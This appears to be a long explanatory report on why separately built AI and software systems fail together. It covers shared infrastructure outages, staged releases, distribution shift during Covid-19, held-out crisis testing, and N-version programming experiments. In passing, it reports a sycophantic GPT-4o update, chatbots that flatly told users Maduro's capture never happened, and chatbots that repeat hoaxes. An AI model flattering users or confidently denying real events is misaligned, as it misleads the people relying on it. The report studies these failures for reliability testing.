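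Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up traffic and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database. A routine query then returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The software that reads the file had a fixed size limit and crashed when the file exceeded it. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

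ChatGPT and Claude were both hard to reach that day because visitors could not get past Cloudflare's checks. As far as anyone has reported, nothing was wrong with either model. A customer could have chosen two models from rival companies, running in different data centers, and still lost access to both.

### An update as the common shock

The clearest case of an update acting as a common shock involved Falcon, a program made by the American company CrowdStrike to monitor computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file describing new attack patterns. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

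CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could not restart properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks all needed their technicians at the same time, much as Waymo's cars had all needed remote staff.

The standard defense is staged release, in which a company sends an update to a small share of machines and checks for trouble before sending it to more. If the first stage had covered 0.1% of those 8.5 million computers, about 8,500 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. By the rule of three, a first stage of 1,000 machines has a 95% chance of revealing any fault that independently crashes at least one machine in 333. A few dozen machines would have been enough to reveal CrowdStrike's fault, because the file crashed so many of the computers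 that loaded it.

CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program itself. The pattern files skipped that process because they were data rather than software and had to go out quickly. Cloudflare's bot-detection file also reached the whole network without a staged release. A tester should therefore ask which changes bypass the stages, including settings, lists and an AI model's standing instructions. OpenAI's outage on 25 July 2026 came from a configuration update that was incompatible with a version of an internal service already in use. It disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers.

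Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually. Some parts of the database had it and others did not, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly failed and recovered. At first the engineers suspected an attack. Rolling out the change gradually in the database did not limit the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network.

Staged release also misses faults that need a rare trigger. If a driving update mishandles traffic signals that have lost power, it would pass every stage in a week without a blackout. Testing on the first 1% of machines can't reveal an overload that begins only when all the machines make a new kind of request. Some faults also take longer to notice than a crash. OpenAI took several days to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a one-hour stage would have given it little evidence of the problem.

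### Mapping shared dependencies

To map shared dependencies, a tester lists everything each service needs to run, then everything its suppliers need, and so on. The list should include login systems, payment systems and human support as well as computing power. The tester then removes each item in turn and counts the services that would stop. An item whose removal would stop both a service and its backup needs attention first.

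Such a map could have shown customers their dependence on Cloudflare before November 2025. After May 2026, when the Memphis contract became public, it could also have shown anyone using Grok as a backup for Claude that the two might fail together. They would not necessarily do so, since Anthropic might be able to move its work to other data centers, but customers would have known to ask whether it could.

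Suppliers often don't disclose the information needed to map shared dependencies. OpenAI (2026) attributed an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at "an infrastructure provider", which it did not name. OpenAI (2026) also reported that, two days earlier, unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider had disrupted the database behind its login system and reduced its backup capacity. A customer can't tell from these reports whether a rival model depends on the same company. Maps also go out of date as contracts change. For example, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the contract between them with 90 days' notice.

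Outage histories can provide indirect evidence of undisclosed dependencies. At the uptimes Notebookcheck reports, ChatGPT and the Claude website would both be down by chance for about three minutes in 90 days. One long overlap, like the one on 3 September, proves little. If the two services repeatedly failed within a minute of each other, at different times of day and without a surge in traffic, a hidden link would be a good explanation. Finding such a pattern takes years of data, though, and this method can't detect a dependency that has never failed.

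### Switching off a component on purpose

Fault injection tests whether a component's failure has the effects expected from the map. Engineers deliberately disable or slow down part of a working system and watch what happens to the rest. Netflix popularized the method in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were available to respond.

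A careful test begins with a prediction, such as "if the login database stops, people who have already signed in can keep working". That was true on 21 July, when OpenAI's login system failed but existing sessions continued. To test such a prediction, engineers disable the database for a small group of users and compare the result with what they predicted. They restore the database immediately if the damage spreads. If the test goes well, they repeat it with a larger group.

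Tests that only switch components off would have missed much of what went wrong in these outages. Cloudflare's file was present but too large. OpenAI (2026) reports that during its incident on 2 June 2026, some requests were only slow, and Codex wrongly rejected others with an error code that normally means a user has sent too many requests. Testers therefore also need to inject delays, oversized files and false error messages.

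Testers also need to test the recovery, which many engineers would treat as the end of the exercise. At AWS, the longest part of the disruption came after the database was back. On 23 July, OpenAI's services had begun to recover when its provider's automatic defenses against floods of malicious traffic cut the network again. To find such problems, they have to keep a component off long enough for a backlog to build up, then restore it under full load.

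A company can inject faults only into systems it controls. Anthropic's customers cannot switch off a data center in Memphis. They can block their own connection to Claude, which tests how their software responds but leaves everyone else's traffic unchanged. Timing faults are even harder to inject. The AWS failure required one program to be slow just as another was deleting old records, and engineers could disable either program many times without producing that combination.

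### Moving to a backup when everyone else moves too

In a failover drill, a company shuts off its main service and moves its work to the backup. Most drills happen when the backup has plenty of spare capacity.

Suppose three AI providers handle 50, 30 and 20 units of traffic, and each has 25% more capacity than it normally uses. If the smallest fails, the other two can handle all 100 units. If the two smaller ones fail together, the largest receives 100 units but can handle only 62.5, so more than a third of requests go unanswered. A customer with 0.01 units of traffic who rehearsed the switch alone would have moved to the largest provider without difficulty.

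Retries make the overload worse. If the software sends each request up to three times before giving up, the largest provider receives about 224 units of traffic, or 3.6 times what it can handle. The extra attempts don't help customers as a whole, because the provider still answers only 62.5 units. They may reduce that number if rejecting requests uses some of the provider's capacity.

A more realistic drill would limit the backup to, say, half the capacity the customer needs. The customer would have to decide which work to drop, such as summarizing old documents, and which to keep, such as answering patients' urgent questions. The customer's software should wait longer after each failed request, with some randomness in the delay, so that thousands of customers do not all retry in the same second. The drill should also check the quality of the answers, since instructions written for one model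 may work badly with another.

The customer still has to guess how much capacity would be left in a real emergency. Providers know their own spare capacity but not how many of their rivals' customers have chosen them as a backup. Reserving a share of the backup's capacity would help if the contract guarantees it during an industry-wide outage. Otherwise, several providers and their largest customers would have to rehearse an outage together, as banks do in some regulators' operational stress tests. For essential work, a smaller model on the customer's own computers may be a better backup than a stronger model that everyone else is also trying to use.

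## How Covid-19 and sudden news events misled many models at once

The world can change after developers collect an AI system's training data, which engineers call distribution shift. The system keeps running, so users don't see the error messages that would alert them to a problem during an outage. Distribution shift hit hospitals and banks within weeks of each other in early 2020, and chatbots face it whenever something surprising happens in the news.

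Take a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learns from past patients, whose records pair some inputs x, such as temperature and blood pressure, with an outcome y, whether the patient developed sepsis. The probability of any combination is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how common the inputs are and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is for a patient who has them. In data drift, P(x) changes, for example because many more patients arrive with a fever. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, for example because the same fever now points to a new virus more often than to bacteria.

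Data drift can make a model's old test score useless even if its accuracy for each kind of patient hasn't changed. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of patients without a fever and 30% of patients with one. If 5% of patients have a fever, the overall error rate is 3.4%. If a pandemic raises that share to 40%, the error rate becomes 13.2%.

Most shifts in a model's input data are local, as when one hospital opens a cancer ward or one bank starts lending to students, but a pandemic changes the inputs at nearly every hospital and bank within weeks. Buying models from different suppliers gives little protection, because no supplier has data from a pandemic before it begins. Nobody can retrain their models until that data has been collected.

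### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model gives hospital patients a risk score and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first Covid-19 case.

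| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell 35% while daily alerts rose 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

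Wong and colleagues did not check which of these patients had sepsis, so they could not say whether the model had become less accurate. Part of the rise in the share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which kept away patients who were healthier than those who remained. But even if the missing 3,525 patients had never set off an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would raise the share to only 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must reflect sicker patients, false alarms or both.

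The distinction mattered less to the nurses than it would to a statistician. Wong and colleagues point out that accurate alerts can also disrupt a short-staffed hospital. They add that many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and that this response may not suit a patient with Covid-19.

All 24 hospitals used the same model, so the study can't show whether a rival product would have behaved differently. The share of patients with alerts generally rose in the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones.

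### Bank models in the same months

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The likely reason was sudden changes in unemployment and mortgage forbearance, where a lender lets a borrower postpone payments. A missed payment is normally a warning sign, but in 2020 it might only have meant that the borrower had accepted forbearance.

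This is weaker evidence than the hospital study because the banks judged their own models and the survey did not measure how much worse the models had become. Traditional statistical models needed adjusting too, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. Bholat and colleagues also found that smaller banks were turning to outside suppliers for their models, and warned of risks to the whole financial system if many banks use the same one.

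### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

A chatbot's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff. The chatbot can get information about later events only from web searches or from the user.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

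Marcus blamed the underlying language models, which are "stuck in the past". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had not searched the first time. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so chatbots use automated rules to decide when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

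The Tow Center's explanation fits the evidence better, but the two are compatible, because a chatbot's failure to search matters only because its model is out of date. Marcus got correct answers from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired's attempt and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. The episode shows that rival chatbots can deny the same event on the same morning, but a single news event and a handful of questions are too little to tell how often they do.

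### With and without web search

Larger tests compare the same models with and without search. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. With search on, each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
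| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

Without search, every model failed on most questions, as one would expect if they shared a gap in knowledge. With search, the results depended heavily on how the model and the search tool worked together. GPT-5.2 rose to 90% with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's.

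In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. On questions about the United States and Canada, the chatbots scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. The scores without search look better than Zhang's partly because these questions were multiple choice with five options, so random guessing would earn 20%.

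Search also creates a shared dependency. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from all four companies gave similar wrong answers to questions in Hindi. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a model that found English-language sources answered with their figure of 10–12%. Users who compared several chatbots could have mistaken the chatbots' agreement for confirmation.

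A model that finds the right page may still treat the news on it as false. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post with examples from February 2026, quotes written reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro described real news from that year as "alternate reality or satire", though its final answers were nearly always reasonable. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model that judged videos by their content alone labeled a real construction accident as fake because it was "highly improbable".

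### The opposite mistake

A chatbot that accepted every report would have been right about Maduro, but it would also repeat every hoax. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims. In 2024, many declined to answer news questions, but a year later they answered every time, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The share of Gemini's answers that contained false information rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's did not change. In January 2026, eleven leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

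The same hoax sometimes misleads chatbots from different companies. Starting in February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. It identified 39 major errors in five months. At least three fake pictures misled models from all three companies. They showed a broken window on a Ryanair plane, Earth from the Artemis II mission, and a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

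OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a service for developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sometimes supplied links to social media posts rather than the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. By then, however, Full Fact had published its corrections online, where Gemini could find them.

### Holding out a whole crisis

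Developers usually test a predictive model by training it on a random four-fifths of their data and scoring it on the rest. If the data includes a crisis, records from that crisis end up in both parts, so the score shows how well the model handles a crisis it has already seen.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans, 9,000 from ordinary years and 1,000 from one recession. In ordinary years, a borrower's savings predict repayment correctly 95% of the time. In the recession, savings make no difference. Half the borrowers work in tourism, and 95% of them default, compared with 5% of the others. Interest rates are below 1% only during the recession.

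With a random split, the model trains on about 7,200 ordinary loans and 800 recession loans. It can learn to use savings when rates are above 1% and tourism employment when they are below. With the recession held out, the model trains only on ordinary loans and learns only the savings rule.

| Test | Correct on ordinary loans | Correct on recession loans |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 95% | 95% |
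| Recession held out | not tested | 50% |

Reporting the recession loans separately would not have exposed the problem, because the model also scores 95% on those loans under the random split. If the next recession comes with high interest rates and hits builders, the rule about tourism workers will be useless and the model will be right about half the time. The lender would then get about 500 mistakes in 1,000 loans instead of the 50 it expected. If five lenders had bought the same model, all five would make these mistakes in the same months, about the same kinds of borrower.

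Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, found this effect in real data. They trained models to predict power outages in counties along the US East Coast from the weather, using only the 28 dates between 2018 and 2023 when at least 40 counties had far more outages than usual. The models did well on a random split. But a storm hits neighboring counties in similar ways, so a model could be trained on one county and tested on its neighbor on the same day. When they held out a whole state or a whole event, the models often failed to beat a null baseline, which typically means predicting the average every time.

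Models sometimes pass this test. Essus and colleagues list earlier work in parts of New England in which models explained up to 80% of the variation in outages when tested on one held-out storm at a time. That work used data from 373 storms, all in a small region.

A useful second step is to give the model a little data from the held-out crisis and test it again. *BRIGHT* (2025), a collection of satellite images for judging damage to buildings, covers 14 disasters. In its first test, the model trains on 13 disasters and is tested on the remaining one. The second test adds one labeled pair of images from the new disaster for training and another for checking the model's progress. Comparing the two scores shows how much the first data from a real emergency would help.

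The number of crises limits what a tester can conclude. The 1,000 loans all come from one recession, so they count as roughly one trial, like a fleet's instances on a single day. Even if a model passed on five separate held-out crises, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar crises, at 95% confidence.

Large pretrained models also make it hard to hold out an event for testing, because their training data may already include it. One of the weather models that Essus and colleagues used was trained on global weather from 1980 to 2023, which included the weather of every held-out event, though not the outages. A chatbot's developers would find it even harder to hold out Covid-19, because it appears throughout the text they train on.

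### Testing only on events after the cutoff

For such models, testers can use events that happened after training ended. Zhang and colleagues built a test of this kind, *LiveNewsBench*, by taking major events from Wikipedia's list of current events and collecting articles about each from around 100 reputable news outlets. GPT-5.1 wrote questions that required information from more than one article, and the researchers kept only those it answered consistently on a second attempt. A person then rejected about 15% of the remaining questions. The researchers plan to replace the questions every quarter because later models will have trained on the old ones.

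The next step is to run every model without search, as a control. Any answer a model gets right this way must have been guessable or already in its training data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% without search on FreshQA, an older test with fixed questions whose answers change over time, so its FreshQA score revealed little about how it handles new events. Even on fresh questions, several models correctly guessed that the CIA was behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, probably because of the agency's long history of covert operations. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for estimating training cutoffs, therefore leaves out scheduled events and anything that general knowledge could answer.

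A test for sudden events also has to be fast. The questions in *LiveNewsBench* can be two months old, and by then the web is full of settled accounts of the event. The Tow Center asked about Maduro two days after the raid, which was already too late to reproduce ChatGPT's error. Testers would need to prepare their software in advance, then ask all the chatbots the same question every few minutes, starting with the first reliable report.

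They should also record the kind of mistake. A chatbot that says it has no information does less harm than one that tells the user the event never happened. *LLMLagBench* found that models declined to answer between 13% (a small Gemma model) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their cutoff. Each round should include some false rumors, because otherwise a chatbot that accepts every claim would score best. For shared failure, the most important result is the largest number of chatbots that were wrong about the same event at the same time.

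### Inventing a major event

Events as disruptive as a pandemic are rare and can't be scheduled, but testers can invent them. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional elections, disasters and economic crises set between 2030 and 2035 to study how models absorb new facts, and its method also suits crisis testing.

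Zheng and colleagues avoided changing established facts, which some earlier tests had done. If a test moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, a model may fail because the claim contradicts the rest of its training data about the country. An invented future event, such as a typhoon in 2032, avoids that conflict. The researchers checked that each event was internally consistent, so that a typhoon's wind speed matched its severity, and that events did not contradict one another. People edited about 35% of the generated people, places and other items to keep the story consistent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, declined to answer about 73% of the questions even when given the relevant facts. Current chatbots may do much better.

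To adapt this to a crisis, testers might invent the sudden closure of the Panama Canal. They would write news reports, official notices and shipping prices that agree with one another, and put them in a copy of the web that only the systems under test can search. Searches would return two short reports at first and ten longer ones an hour later. The testers would ask each system the same questions at both stages, then repeat the exercise with an ordinary event from the same date, such as a football result. If a system reported the football result correctly but denied the closure, that would show that it can search but handles surprising news badly.

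Scoring is harder when a model suspects that the news is simulated. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly treated real news as a simulation, but in this test the same suspicion would be correct. To avoid penalizing it, testers can ask what the available sources report and whether they are consistent, instead of asking whether the canal has really closed.

The same approach works for models that predict numbers. Before March 2020, a hospital could have taken a month of old records, removed the patients who came for planned operations, added copies of records from a severe flu season, and counted the alerts. The result would not have matched Covid-19 exactly, but it could have helped the hospital find out whether its nurses could handle 40% more alerts.

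### If the next crisis is different

One objection to tests based on past crises, or on crises that people can imagine, is that they prepare a system for the wrong event. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) gives this some support, because it attributes the banks' trouble to a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or historical predictors alone.

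The objection is strong against training a model on old crises and assuming that it is now safe. The lender's model in the example learned its rule about tourism workers this way. The objection is weaker against holding a crisis out, because the model is then tested on something it has never seen, as it will be in the next crisis. The tester learns how the model behaves when its inputs become unfamiliar, and whether anyone notices. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a model that breaks down in the one recession it hasn't seen will probably break down in others, while one that performs well may have been lucky. Holding out several very different crises in turn, and judging the model by its worst result, reduces the role of luck. Bank regulators have studied for longer than AI developers how severe an invented crisis should be.

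No set of tests will cover every crisis, so the Bank of England also recommends more continuous monitoring. In the hospital study, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9–10% for eight weeks before the first Covid-19 case. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off two weeks after that case, roughly a week before Michigan paused its alerts. An alarm based on the total number of alerts would have been slower, because the total was still slightly below normal one week after the first case.

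Monitoring works less well for concept drift. If the inputs look normal but their relationship to default has changed, a bank may find out only when borrowers default months later. By then, every bank with a similar model may have approved thousands of bad loans.

Someone also has to be able to switch the model off quickly, which Wong and colleagues describe as a responsibility of any health system that uses AI alerts. The people who take over the work need to rehearse it. Nurses who lost the sepsis alerts had to watch for sepsis themselves during some of the busiest weeks of their careers. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave of Covid-19 died or had to move to intensive care.

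## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail together

Before the pandemic, no supplier could have offered hospitals a model trained on Covid-19. In less extreme cases, using different models seems a natural protection against simultaneous failure, because separate teams should make different mistakes. Researchers have tested that idea since the 1980s, first with programs written by people and more recently with AI models.

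### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and the majority decides the output. The method is as reliable as promised only if the programs fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986.

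Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simplified missile-defense system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

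Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 702 of the million inputs, or 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

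Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had called the method less reliable than the theory predicted, not useless. By the published counts, a randomly chosen trio of the programs, deciding by majority, would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million. The average single program failed 19 times as often, but if the programs had failed independently, the trio would have failed on only about one input in a million.

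### Why separate work doesn't produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let t(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability t(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over all inputs

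P(both fail) = (mean of t)² + variance of t.

The first term is the prediction if the systems fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times the rate expected under independence. This can happen even if the programmers had no contact and copied nothing from one another.

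The same reasoning shows when voting helps. If 10% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three programs fails only 2.8% of the time. If half of them fail, the vote also fails half the time, so voting doesn't help in the example above. If 60% fail, the vote fails 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises the failure rate further.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and each combination produced one program. After 200 entry tests, they ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs.

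These programs were more reliable than the students' programs, and 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was again a geometry error. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Using different coding tools often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different tools and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

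The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was about ten in 1986 and less than four in 2026, but this drop is poor evidence that AI programmers are more independent than students. One very bad program in the 2026 experiment failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, the others failed together on at least 419 inputs, compared with about 31 if their failures were independent.

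Ron and colleagues also tried every possible trio of programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, most of the improvement came from outvoting the one bad program, whose failures account for 218 of the 387. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs share a core of 419 failing inputs. On those inputs, voting only reduces the failure rate from 37.5% for a random program to 31% for a random trio.

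In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. This gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt helped much less than changing the model.

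### Four ways to measure overlap

Two chatbots can both get a question wrong and still give different answers, so researchers measure failure overlap in several ways. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 40 questions, and on 24 of those they choose the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint errors relative to chance | 40 ÷ 10 | 4 |
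| Correlation between errors | (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |
| CAPA | (0.864 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813) | 0.27 |

The first two measures suit cases where any failure does harm, such as two medical chatbots that both miss an emergency. The other two also depend on whether the models give the same wrong answer, which matters when people treat agreement as confirmation.

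Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the third measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* to compare 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

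Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared characteristic contributed to agreement. A shared developer added about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often in the first collection and about five points more often in the second. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Comparing errors can therefore point to a possible shared dependency that the suppliers have not disclosed.

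*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). CAPA takes the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, subtracts the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by the largest possible excess. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers.

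Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key could distort both studies, because when the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer count as sharing a mistake.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Many of the weaker models made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. Testers therefore can't assume that stronger models' failures will overlap more, or less, without measuring the overlap on the task.

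Making a system more accurate may also do little to reduce the failures it shares with others. Stanford HAI describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. When one system improved, the people whom the other systems already classified correctly gained most, and the people whom every system got wrong gained least.

### Three forecasters or one?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how similar three models' errors were when they predicted real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By Kish's formula, the three models would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost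 unchanged, at 0.78.

The correlation between the models' errors overstates how much their reasoning has in common, though Spiro describes them as "a single oracle with noise". Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. Suppose that 30% of events happen, and two forecasters give every event a probability of 30%, plus or minus a few points of independent noise. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99 because the same events surprise them both, even though neither has made an avoidable mistake.

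Spiro reports that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research. A fairer comparison would have used the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

### From ordinary inputs to a common shock

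Most of these experiments used inputs that systems might meet on any day. Eckhardt and Lee's formula also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, while a common shock changes it. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs defeated half of all programs. If a shock makes those hard inputs more common, the numbers change as follows:

| Share of hard inputs | One program fails | Two fail together | Independence prediction | Ratio |
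|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.0025% | 100 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 10 |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Joint failures become a hundred times more common, while the ratio falls from 100 to 1. A tester who reported only the ratio would conclude that the programs were most independent on the worst day. The rate of joint failure during the shock is more useful, but testers can't calculate it from ordinary days without knowing how common the hard inputs will become.

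Testing on ordinary inputs can also miss a flaw that several systems share. Four of the 27 student programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times. In a problem about connected areas on a grid, Nogueira and colleagues found that the 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most relied on the same mistaken shortcut. A shock that produces many inputs that expose such a flaw could make all the affected programs fail at once, even if they rarely did so before.

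The most direct evidence comes from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations the number of joint failures was above that expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. They concluded that failures become more aligned under difficult conditions.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the score tends to rise with the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average. With ten tests, the score can't exceed 3, even if two programs fail the same ones. A rough conversion to correlations gives 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases, so the true increase may be small. An unusually large input is also a much milder test than a pandemic or a blackout.

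In other cases, products are less likely to fail together than the overlap between their models suggests. The chatbots that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture and those that got it right all relied on models with old training data, and the likely difference was whether the product searched the web. Two robotaxi companies could run identical software and still not stall together in a blackout if one had enough remote staff. A benchmark of the models alone would not measure either difference.

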